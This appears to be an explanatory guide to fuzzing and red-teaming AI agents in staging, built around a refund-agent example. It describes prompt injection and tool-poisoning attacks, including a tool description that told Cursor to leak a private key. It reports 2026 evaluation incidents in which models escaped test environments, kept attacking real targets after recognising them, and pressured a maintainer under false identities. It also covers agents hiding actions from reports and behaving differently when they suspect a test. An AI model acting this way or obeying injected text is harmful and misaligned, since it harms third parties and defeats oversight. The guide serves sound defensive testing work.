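# Semantic fuzz testing and red-teaming of AI agents in staging: prompt abuse, poisoned tools and what follows from the results

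## What is being tested, and what do semantic fuzzing and tool poisoning mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or moving money, and carries them out through software tools. Semantic fuzz testing and red-teaming are two ways to look for an agent's failures before release. A semantic fuzzer is a program that gives the agent many varied, meaningful inputs and checks what the agent does with each. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers with a stated goal, such as obtaining a password or an unauthorised payment. Developers can do both in staging, a copy of the agent's working environment without real users, money or data.

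Suppose, as a running example, that a shop has an agent that handles customer email. The agent has four tools: `read_email` opens a message, `lookup_order` fetches an order record, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_reply` answers the customer. The agent may refund up to 200 dollars. Its user is the support employee who gives it work, and customers reach it only through their emails.

### The parts of an agent build

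In an April 2026 article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. Anthropic adds that an attacker can exploit even a sound model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Testing requires a slightly more detailed breakdown. An agent build, meaning one exact version of an agent, consists of its model, its system prompt (the standing instructions developers write for it), its tools and their descriptions, its memory, its permissions, and any filters that screen text on the way in or out.

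A test result applies only to the build that was tested, because changing any part of the agent can change what it does. Replacing the model, for example, can change how often attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, mostly of the 2025 generation, in a shared set of 41 scenarios. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose their own targets, so the two models did not face identical attacks, but the organisers concealed the models' names and a seventeenfold gap is large.

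Filters also affect test results. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat tools. Attacks succeeded in just under a quarter of cases against the best-performing agents of that year. Adding a detector for injected text reduced this to 8%. Those models are long out of date, but the result still shows that changing one part of a build can change the outcome without retraining the model.

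Swapping the model is technically easy. The harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works with any model behind a compatible interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these become outdated as models improve. A new model in an old harness is therefore a new build to test, even if the surrounding code is unchanged. The refund agent also becomes a new build to test if its developers reword the description of `issue_refund` or move the 200-dollar limit from the system prompt into the tool's code.

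Outsiders can change a build as well. Many agents find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, points out that whoever runs an MCP server can rewrite a tool's description after the customer has approved it. It recommends pinning each tool to a fixed version and verifying the description with a checksum before use. Without such safeguards, developers can't be sure they are running the build they tested.

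### One request through the loop

An agent works in a loop. It reads its input, decides what to do, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until the task is finished. Suppose the support employee types, "Deal with the new message from the customer about the lamp." The harness first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will receive. This includes the system prompt, the descriptions of the four tools, anything in the agent's memory, and the employee's message. The model then generates a request to call `read_email`, but it doesn't open the email itself. The harness checks permissions, runs the tool and adds the email's text to the context.

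On the next pass, the model receives everything so far, including the email, and requests `lookup_order`. The order record is added to the context. On the following pass, the model calls `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. A hostile sentence in the email is still in the context at this point, several steps after it entered. The model then calls `send_reply`, and the agent finishes by briefly telling the employee what it has done. If the employee asks a follow-up question, the next prompt usually includes the earlier tool calls and their outputs. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a harness that includes the whole history in this way.

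Hostile text can enter this loop at several places, and each has its own set of possible authors.

| Text in the model's context | Who can write it | Name of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | The support employee | Direct prompt injection |
| An email, or a note in an order record | Any customer, or anyone who has the shop's address | Indirect prompt injection |
| A tool's description or output | Whoever maintains the tool or runs its server | Tool poisoning |
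| Memory from earlier sessions | Anyone whose text the agent once saved | Memory poisoning |

### Injection and poisoning

In direct prompt injection, the agent's own user types the hostile instructions. For example, an employee might try to talk the refund agent into paying a friend. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read as it works. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection when researchers mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. It showed that text invisible to a human reader of a web page could steer the Bing chat assistant when it read the same page. Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on how a company deploys its agent. If the shop put the refund agent behind a chat window, customers would become its users, and a hostile instruction that had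 been indirect injection in an email would be direct injection in the chat.

Both attacks work because language models operate on text and, as Debenedetti and colleagues put it, lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. Telling the refund agent to disregard requests in emails would not solve this, because it has to consider some of them. "Please refund my broken lamp" is a request that it should weigh under the shop's rules, while a paragraph posing as a notice from head office that the limit has gone up is an attack. Both arrive as ordinary English, possibly in the same message. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, describes agents as vulnerable to "confused deputy" attacks, an older security term for tricking a program into using its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Here, an email sender who cannot issue refunds tricks the agent into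 issuing one.

Tool poisoning means altering a tool's description, output or behaviour so that it misleads the agent. Invariant Labs popularised the term in April 2025, using it only for hostile instructions in MCP tool descriptions. The model receives these descriptions in full, while users typically see a shortened version. In one demonstration, the company connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a private key file and pass its contents as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm and then did so, but the confirmation dialog did not show the full argument. In another demonstration, the adding tool's description contained false rules about a separate, trustworthy email tool, and the agent sent every email to the attacker. A poisoned tool can therefore cause harm without being called, as long as its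 description is in the agent's context.

Some papers still use "tool poisoning" for descriptions alone. The wider sense, which includes outputs, is more useful for testing because a tool with a harmless description can still return malicious output. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code scanner on an attacker's server that returns normal warnings until the user relies on it, and later returns instructions to send out a secret file. Poisoned descriptions and outputs are strictly special cases of indirect injection, but the separate name is useful because the fix differs. The fix for a poisoned tool is to remove it, whereas `read_email` is working correctly when it returns a hostile email.

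### Why a functional test can pass during a hijack

A functional test checks whether the agent did the task its user gave it. A hijacked agent may well have done that task and also something the user didn't ask for. Suppose a customer's email asks where a parcel is and also contains hidden instructions to refund an unrelated order. The agent looks up the parcel, refunds 180 dollars and replies with the correct delivery date. A test that checks the reply will pass, and so will a test of the 200-dollar limit, because the refund is below it.

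In one scenario from a competition by Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A spoofed marketing message contains instructions to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user receives an ordinary-looking summary. Most of the scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts.

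The remedy is to check the user's task and the attacker's task separately. AgentDojo pairs each legitimate task with an injection task, which is the forbidden action the test attack tries to cause, and gives each its own check. It now offers over 900 such pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It determines success by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards to see, for example, whether an email was sent or money was moved. For the refund agent, that means checking the payment ledger as well as the reply.

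### From line noise to meaningful variation

Fuzzing began during a storm, when rain put stray characters into the commands of a researcher working from home over a telephone line. He expected noise on the line but was surprised that it crashed standard programs. The idea became a graduate class project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the autumn of 1988 and led to *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), which *Communications of the ACM* published in December 1990. The researchers wrote a program called fuzz that produced random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. Between 24% and 33% of the programs they tried on each system crashed or hung. They looked only for these failures and did not check whether programs that ended normally had produced the right output.

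Programs that expect structured input first parse it (the syntactic stage), then check that it makes sense and act on it (the semantic stage). Random characters test such programs poorly because they rarely get past the parser. Even well-formed input often fails the semantic checks. In *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest*, Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues (2018) generated random documents with correct syntax for Maven, a tool for building software, and only 0.09% passed those checks. Their program, Zest, starts from a generator that makes a series of random choices, such as how many sections a document has and what each is called. It records those choices as a string of bits and changes a few bits at a time, so that every change yields another well-formed document. Zest favours documents that are valid and reach new parts of the code. It found ten new bugs in five Java programs, needing at most ten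 minutes on average for each. "Semantic" in this older usage refers to the stage of the program under test. The difficulty remains. Vikram (2026) explains in *Fuzzing with Agents?* that a program rejects overly random input early, while overly simple input never reaches the deep logic where the interesting bugs are.

An agent has no parser to reject a garbled email, but Zhang and colleagues expect a model to reject or ignore most randomly mutated prompts. The refund agent would probably ask the customer to write again, and the test would never reach `issue_refund`. A semantic fuzzer for agents therefore varies the meaning of a text, or keeps the meaning fixed and varies the wording. It starts with an input called a seed and makes changed versions of it, called mutations.

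*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), a study of how agents use stored memories, separates mutations that preserve a question's meaning from mutations that change what it asks for. It alters one input at a time so that any difference in behaviour within a pair of tests has only one possible source. For the refund agent, a seed might be an honest request for a 180-dollar refund for a broken lamp. A paraphrase should lead to the same refund, but a version asking for 220 dollars should not.

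Mutations can turn a prompt into nonsense, so fuzzers need a quality check. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) discards a mutated prompt when its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model, is more than twice that of the seed. The fuzzer in *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection* (2026) can still change individual characters, as well as meaning-bearing words or both together. Including character changes seems sensible, since an odd spelling that makes no difference to the model may still get a hostile sentence past a filter.

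Two other habits of classical fuzzing need replacing. Fuzzers for ordinary software treat a newly reached branch of code as a sign of new behaviour. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent runs the same code whether it is reading a file or overwriting one, so they record the sequence of tools it calls instead. Crashes are also a weak signal. *ToFu* (2026) gives the example of a file tool that should stay inside one folder but accepts a path leading out of it, fetches a system file and returns normally. To catch such failures, the tester needs an oracle, meaning a rule, program or judge that decides whether a run counts as a failure. The oracle must be based on what the tool was supposed to do.

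### How fuzzing differs from red-teaming

Fuzzing means generating many test inputs, and it does not require an attacker. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, fuzzed 402 skills (packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent) using only requests that a legitimate user might make. In 120 of them, the agent broke a safety rule written in the skill itself. One document-management skill required confirmation before any deletion "in interactive mode". When asked to delete a document, the agent judged that the phrase did not apply to an autonomous program and deleted it without confirmation, a failure that screening for hostile text would not have caught.

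Red-teaming starts from the adversary's goal and allows any means of reaching it, including a person writing a clever email. The competition described above was large-scale manual red-teaming. Red-teaming and fuzzing overlap when a fuzzer carries out the attack. In *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) used a fuzzer that, like an outside attacker, could alter only the material the agent reads. It shortened, expanded, rephrased and combined known attacks, prioritizing those that worked on more tasks. Against an AgentDojo agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini, it reached a 71% success rate, nearly double that of the benchmark's own attacks. The approach has also worked against a newer model. In a different and much smaller test in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found working variants for nine of ten malicious skills against the OpenClaw personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6.

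For the refund agent, a fuzzer that isn't simulating an attacker would send honest refund requests for 199 and 201 dollars, for amounts spelled out in words, and for two broken items whose prices together exceed the limit. A red-teamer would try to get 180 dollars for an order that never existed. Once the red-teamer has an email that works, a fuzzer can use it as a seed and look for variants that would still work after a fix aimed only at the original wording.

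## How is a hostile test in staging designed and contained?

Before the first run, testers have to decide what the attacker may do and what counts as a failure. If they do this carelessly, nobody can interpret the results. They also have to build a copy of the workplace where the agent can fail without hurting anyone. A carelessly built copy can do real damage, as several AI companies and a government institute found in 2026 when models under test acted against real organisations.

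### Designing the test

Designing a hostile test begins with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what text they can put in front of the agent and what they know about it. For the shop's refund agent, the attacker might be a stranger who can send one email, has read the shop's public refund policy and has never seen the system prompt. A success rate means little without a threat model, because an attacker who could also edit order records would presumably succeed more often against the same build. Debenedetti and colleagues' 2024 tests in AgentDojo offer some support for this. Attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the team-chat environment, and the researchers suggest this may be because the attacker there controls a large share of what the tools return.

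What the attacker knows about the target also matters. The same researchers tried a generic hostile message with and without the names of the model and the user. Correct names raised the success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, but a single wrong name cut it to about 23%. A tester who reuses an attack written for another model without changing the name could therefore record about half the success rate that a competent attacker would achieve.

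Next, testers list the forbidden outcomes, each concrete enough to check against a record. "The agent must not refund an order that belongs to someone other than the sender" is specific enough, because a program can compare the two names, while "The agent must not be manipulated" is too vague. Testers should also note how serious each outcome would be, since an average can hide the worst ones. For example, the *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking (January 2025) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes testing an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, with five injection tasks. These ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious script often succeeded and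 were highly consequential.

The agent also has to be capable of producing the forbidden outcome. If the refund agent can't work out how to refund two orders at once, a test that tries to trick it into doing so will always pass. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, AgentDojo deals with this by also running each injection task alone, as if the user had asked for it. This check matters most for weak models. Debenedetti and colleagues found that less capable models were often harder to attack, and suggest that these models failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried to follow the injection.

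The legitimate tasks must lead the agent to the hostile text, and they should vary in the tools they require. Summarising an email requires only `read_email`, while settling a complaint may also require `issue_refund`. One defence in AgentDojo has the model choose the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted data. This reduced attack success to 7.5%, but it cannot help when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as in 17% of the test cases. A suite of only summarising tasks would therefore make this defence look better than it is. Each task also needs a run without any attack, so that testers can tell damage done by the attack from the agent's ordinary errors.

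Testers then place the hostile material where the attacker in the threat model could write, inside content that otherwise looks normal. In AgentDojo, injections near the end of a tool's response worked best, with average success rates of up to 70% against GPT-4o. Testers who always put the hostile material at the start would probably underestimate the risk.

Testers should write the oracle before they see any results, so that they aren't tempted to redefine failure afterwards. Where possible, the oracle should be an ordinary program that compares records from before and after the run. A language model can judge outcomes that leave no clear mark in the records, such as a misleading summary, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a successful injection might hijack the judge as well.

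The last decision is how many runs to make. For example, ten legitimate tasks, four forbidden outcomes, five wordings of each attack and ten repeats make 2,000 runs. The repeats are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same input. If each attempt independently has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every scenario had had a 57% chance per attempt, the figure would have been close to 100%, so in some scenarios the attack must have failed almost every time. The number of repeats should reflect how many attempts an attacker could realistically make. A customer can send 25 emails for free, although someone at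 the shop may notice.

### Using published lists to find gaps

A threat model covers only the attacks its author thought of, but published lists of agent risks can help find others. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, developed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 specialists (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links six of the ten categories to a named incident or exploit. The table below applies OWASP's categories to the refund agent, with illustrative tests.

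| OWASP category | Possible test on the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An email about one order contains instructions to refund another |
| Tool misuse | The agent refunds the same lamp three times, staying under the limit each time |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent finds a supervisor's login in an order note and uses it to exceed 200 dollars |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The description of `lookup_order` changes after the shop has approved it |
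| Unexpected code execution | None, as long as no tool runs code |
| Memory and context poisoning | An email on Monday plants a false refund rule that the agent applies on Tuesday |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | None, because the agent works alone |
| Cascading failures | A false recall notice leads the agent to refund every order in the queue |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive summary leads the employee to approve an unjustified refund |
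| Rogue agents | With no attacker present, the agent makes a refund and leaves it out of its report |

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, published a longer list in its August 2025 red-teaming guide. An online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, sets out the guide's 12 threat categories, some of which have no direct equivalent in the OWASP list. One of these, "checker-out-of-the-loop", covers cases where the person or program meant to check the agent is unavailable. Another covers exhaustion of computing resources or service quotas, and a third covers agents whose actions leave no usable trail. A test of the refund agent could easily overlook the third, but the shop would need that trail to find out where its money had gone.

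The CSA guide is also more practical. It breaks each category into smaller tests with step-by-step instructions, and divides the work into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. It suggests measures such as the share of attempts that succeed, the time needed to contain a problem and the number of malicious actions that nobody detected. The last two help evaluate the people and systems around the agent, which an attack success rate does not cover.

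Testers still have to do much of the design themselves. The CSA guide excludes threat modelling, which the organisation covers in a separate framework, MAESTRO. A general list also can't include the shop's 200-dollar limit, its normal refund tasks or the ledger entry that would reveal a theft. A team could also complete the list without testing thoroughly, by making one feeble attempt in each category.

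### AgentDojo as a worked example

AgentDojo implements most of these design choices. Its first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same simulated workplace, which gave 629 test cases across four workplaces.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Team chat | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
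| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one pair from the office environment, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day, and the attacker wants a security code from the inbox. Python objects represent the inbox, calendar and file store, and each tool is a function that reads or changes them. Some of the stored text contains placeholders. Before a run, the attack code receives the injection task and returns hostile text to fill these placeholders. The agent then works on the user's question, choosing its own tool calls.

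Each user task comes with a correct sequence of calls, so the designers know which records the agent will open and can put the hostile text there. Separate checks on the user's task and the attacker's task are used to calculate three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs of user and attacker tasks in which the attacker's goal is met. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, so a correct answer does not count if the attacker also steals a code.

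The tasks vary widely in difficulty, with some user tasks requiring up to 18 tool calls and injection tasks taking between one and 20 steps. An agent that fails to complete a difficult injection task can appear to have resisted the attack. For example, no attack fully succeeded on a travel task that required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information, but the agent often did one of the two. Testers who recorded only complete success would have missed these bookings and leaks.

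Researchers still use AgentDojo but have had to maintain it. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in its scenarios and adding new injection tasks, including mass theft of files and personalised phishing. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes runs with 13 models from six providers in all four workplaces. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which minimises random variation in their output. This makes comparisons between models cleaner but suppresses some variation a persistent attacker could exploit.

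### Building the copy

AgentDojo's workplaces are generic, so a company testing its own agent has to build a copy of the workplace that agent uses. The replica tools should have the same names, descriptions and arguments as the real ones. Otherwise the testers are examining a different build. In staging, `issue_refund` would write to a dummy ledger and `send_reply` would put messages in a folder that no customer can see. Both should reproduce the real tools' refusals and error messages, because an agent that meets an error may look for another way to finish its task. A language model could imitate the tools, which would save programming, but Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an injection might fool that model as well as the agent.

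The copy also needs invented customers and orders, since the agent may leak whatever it can read. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote some of AgentDojo's records by hand and generated others with language models, then inspected all of the generated ones. Testers can add a marker to such a record, which is a unique invented string, such as a false account number in one customer's notes. If a text search finds the marker in an outgoing email, the agent has leaked that record. The search would miss a number that the agent had spelled out in words or encoded, so a clean result doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

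Passwords and access keys in staging should work only there but carry the same permissions as the real ones. Broader permissions could cause failures that are impossible in real use, and narrower ones could hide failures that are possible. The network should block every outside connection except those on a short approved list. The list usually includes the connection to the model, which often runs on its provider's servers. The harness should control that connection so that the agent's tools cannot use it for anything else.

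Testers need complete traces because an agent's account of its actions can be wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automated red-teaming, which can send hostile prompts and score the replies but does not record tool calls. If an agent replies that it will disable a firewall, PyRIT can log the reply but cannot show whether the agent tried to do it. The organisation recommends recording tool calls separately and comparing them with what the model said. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) adds that any roles, memory or permissions in a PyRIT test are simulated. A refusal in such a test is therefore evidence about the model, but little evidence that the access controls around it work.

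Finally, testers restore the ledger, inbox, memory and conversation after each run. Without this reset, a false rule that the agent saved in run 12 could cause a failure in run 13, and the testers would blame the wrong email. Some attacks, however, depend on state that persists between tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an injection could instruct an agent to wait until a later task gives it the right tools, which the original AgentDojo did not cover. To test for such attacks, testers should reset the environment only after a whole series of tasks.

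### When test environments reached real systems

No copy is complete, and the missing parts can spoil a test. If the refund agent normally checks deliveries on a courier's website, it can't do so from a sealed network. Testers can build a replica of the website, which takes work and may be inaccurate, or open a connection to the real one, which gives a misbehaving agent a way out.

This conflict is sharpest in cyber evaluations, where testers instruct a model to break into a computer system. A common format is capture the flag, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026 several of these evaluations ended with models attacking real organisations. The evaluators had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, whereas testers of the refund agent would normally keep its filters on and would not tell it to attack anything. The incidents are therefore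 good evidence about how isolation fails, but weak evidence about how often an office agent would misbehave.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 past runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published hostile software that ran on 15 real systems.

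Other companies had used the same contractor. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after Irregular misconfigured a test. In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular attributes the incident to the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed. On 18 September, Google confirmed three incidents from May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, also cites an unnamed source who said the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular says a single issue caused the breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the incidents were more about managing a supplier than about four companies losing control of their models.

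That seems right about the cause, but it doesn't explain everything the models did. In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning and continued anyway. In the Hugging Face case, the models got through a barrier instead of finding an open connection. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the connection was open on purpose.

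AISI's *Incident Report*, released in early August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it to approach people.

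A sentence in the prompt cannot isolate any staging environment from the internet. Anthropic believes that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations, and watching the logs during them, would have revealed the problem sooner. Its earliest incident dated from April, three months before the review. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but they were relying on general monitoring. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and will require a specific justification for internet access. Where a contractor runs the environment, both sides need to agree in writing on which connections should be open and who checks them.

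Invented names also need checking. In one of Anthropic's incidents, and in Google's, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. The refund agent's imaginary customers should have addresses with endings such as `.example` or `.test`, which internet standards reserve for such uses, so that the addresses can never belong to anyone.

The design of a task can lead an agent to break the rules. Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that made the problem seem unsolvable within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking, although some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. It now plans to check that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic similarly thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet.

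In the AISI case, one agent left public messages and accounts on the internet that later agents found and used. Resetting the test machines could not remove them, so the later runs were not independent of the earlier one. Any open connection creates this problem, even if nobody is harmed.

None of this settles how realistic a test should be. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports Irregular's view that models need internet access for a full test of their cyber capabilities. The case for an open connection is much weaker for an agent that handles refunds, because it uses only a handful of outside services and its developers can probably copy those.

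### When a model suspects a test

The usual concern is that a model that recognises a test will behave more carefully than it would in real work, so the agent looks safer in staging than it will be in use. In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of an exercise. Mythos 5 at first wrote that publishing its hostile software would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026, which was correct, and partly because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections, which were genuine.

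More realism would not have corrected that error, because real details had misled the model. Opus 4.7 continued even after identifying a real target, and in two of its four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

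In a staging test, an agent's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the attack success rate in either direction. If the refund agent suspects a trap, it may reject an email that it would have obeyed in production. If it concludes that the money isn't real, it may approve a refund that it would have questioned in production. The testers may not know which effect is larger for their build.

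Searching traces for the agent's remarks about being tested is a useful start. Comparing runs with and without such remarks gives only weak evidence that suspicion changed the result, because a clumsy attack may cause both the suspicion and the refusal. A better method is to keep the attack the same and change one sign of a test at a time, for example by replacing obviously fake customer names with plausible ones. If the success rate changes, that sign is affecting the result. The system prompt should be exactly the one that will be used in production, with no mention of a test.

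Even full traces may not show whether an agent believed it was acting in the real world. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. It says its analysis so far gives a mixed picture.

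## How does a semantic fuzzer search for inputs that change what an agent does?

A good staging copy lets testers run thousands of inputs safely, but most will reveal nothing new. For example, nearly every variation on a refund email leads the agent to do what it did before. After each run, a semantic fuzzer therefore has to decide which inputs are worth changing further. Fuzzers for language models and agents mostly share one basic loop and differ mainly in how they choose those inputs.

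### The basic loop

The fuzzer starts with a pool of seeds, which for the refund agent might be twenty emails, some legitimate and some containing simple injections. It selects a seed and uses a language model to write a changed version. The harness puts the new email in the staging inbox, runs the agent and records the trace. The oracle then checks the ledger and the outgoing mail for a forbidden outcome. If it finds one, the fuzzer saves the email as a failure. Otherwise, if the run was interesting enough, the fuzzer adds the email to the pool, where it can be selected and changed again. The loop stops after a fixed number of runs or a fixed amount of time.

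Using a language model to write the mutations can introduce errors. Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary*, from about late 2024, describes an internal fuzzer called fuzzai. When fuzzai uses a model to reword a hostile prompt, the model sometimes refuses, or follows the prompt instead of rewording it. Salesforce added judges to detect these unusable outputs. Without them, a fuzzer could send the agent a refusal message and record that the agent had resisted an attack. Fuzzai led to nearly 60 findings in eight of the company's AI technologies.

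The first fuzzers of this kind looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to produce output it was trained to refuse. GPTFuzzer (2023), one of several that Zhang and colleagues summarise, used a tree search to select seeds and a language model to mutate them. FuzzLLM, another, split jailbreaks into parts, such as templates and constraints, and recombined them. PromptFuzz (2024), also in their summary, tested for prompt injection. It ranked its seeds and mutation methods, then concentrated on the best. Jailbreaking a chat model is easier than attacking an agent. GPTFuzzer controls the model's whole input and works in a single turn, whereas someone who emails the refund agent controls one item in its context, and the agent may take several steps before the attack has any effect.

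### When success or failure is the only signal

Wang and colleagues designed AgentVigil (2025) for this harder situation. Cohen (2025) calls it AgentFuzzer in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see inside the agent and learns only whether an attack worked, for example by checking whether a stolen document has arrived. If 99 of 100 attack emails fail, the attacker can't tell which of the 99 came closest to working, so the search can become little better than random guessing.

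AgentVigil compensates by starting with strong seeds, which are attack templates collected from earlier research and online sources. It also tests each new template on a sample of user tasks and injection tasks, which gives a success rate instead of a single yes or no. The template's score combines that rate with a bonus for succeeding where all earlier templates failed.

AgentVigil chooses the next seed with a rule called UCB1, which balances seeds that have scored well against seeds it has rarely tried. In its standard form, the rule adds √(2 ln N / n) to a seed's average score, where N is the total number of selections so far and n is the number of times this seed was selected. Suppose that after 11 selections, seed A has an average score of 0.4 from ten tries and seed B has 0.2 from one try. A's total is about 1.09 and B's is about 2.39, so the fuzzer tries B next. B's bonus shrinks each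 time it is selected, so the fuzzer will soon return to A unless B's score improves.

AgentVigil reached a 71% success rate against an agent running on o3-mini, compared with 38% for AgentDojo's handwritten attacks. About three-quarters of that improvement came from better seeds. AgentVigil's starting collection reached 63% before any fuzzing, and ten rounds of mutation added the last eight points. The search was short, with only three new templates per round, and a longer one might have added more. But seeds also limited the search. When Wang and colleagues started from AgentDojo's handwritten attacks instead, progress stalled after about four rounds.

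The resulting attacks were also specific to the models they were developed on. On tasks held back from the search, the five best templates together succeeded 65% of the time against o3-mini, but 19% against GPT-4o and 4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The handwritten attacks did slightly better against those two models, at 25% and 8%. These models are all old now, but the result is a reason to rerun the search whenever the model in a build changes, instead of replaying attacks that worked on the previous one.

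In Cohen's fuzzer for browser agents, each test page contains a link that the agent should never click, so a click shows that the attack worked. This signal prevents most false alarms, but it can't distinguish a near miss from an attack that the agent ignored.

### Tool calls as a sign of progress

Unlike outside attackers, testers in staging can read the agent's trace. VeriGrey, the March 2026 fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, uses this advantage by putting a small wrapper around each tool that records the tool's name and arguments, then passes the call on unchanged.

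VeriGrey first runs every seed once and stores the resulting sequences of tool calls. Whenever a mutated attack fails, VeriGrey compares its sequence with the stored ones and adds the attack to the pool if the sequence is unfamiliar. When VeriGrey later selects that attack as a seed, it creates one mutation for each new behavior the attack produced: a call to a new tool, a new transition from one tool to the next, or a new sequence as a whole.

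Suppose the refund agent's only trace so far is `read_email`, `lookup_order`, `send_reply`. The table shows how four possible next traces would score, each compared only with that first trace.

| Next trace | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Mutations earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email`, `lookup_order`, `send_reply` | No | No | No | 0 |
| `read_email`, `lookup_order` | No | No | Yes | 1 |
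| `read_email`, `lookup_order`, `read_email`, `send_reply` | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| `read_email`, `lookup_order`, `issue_refund` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

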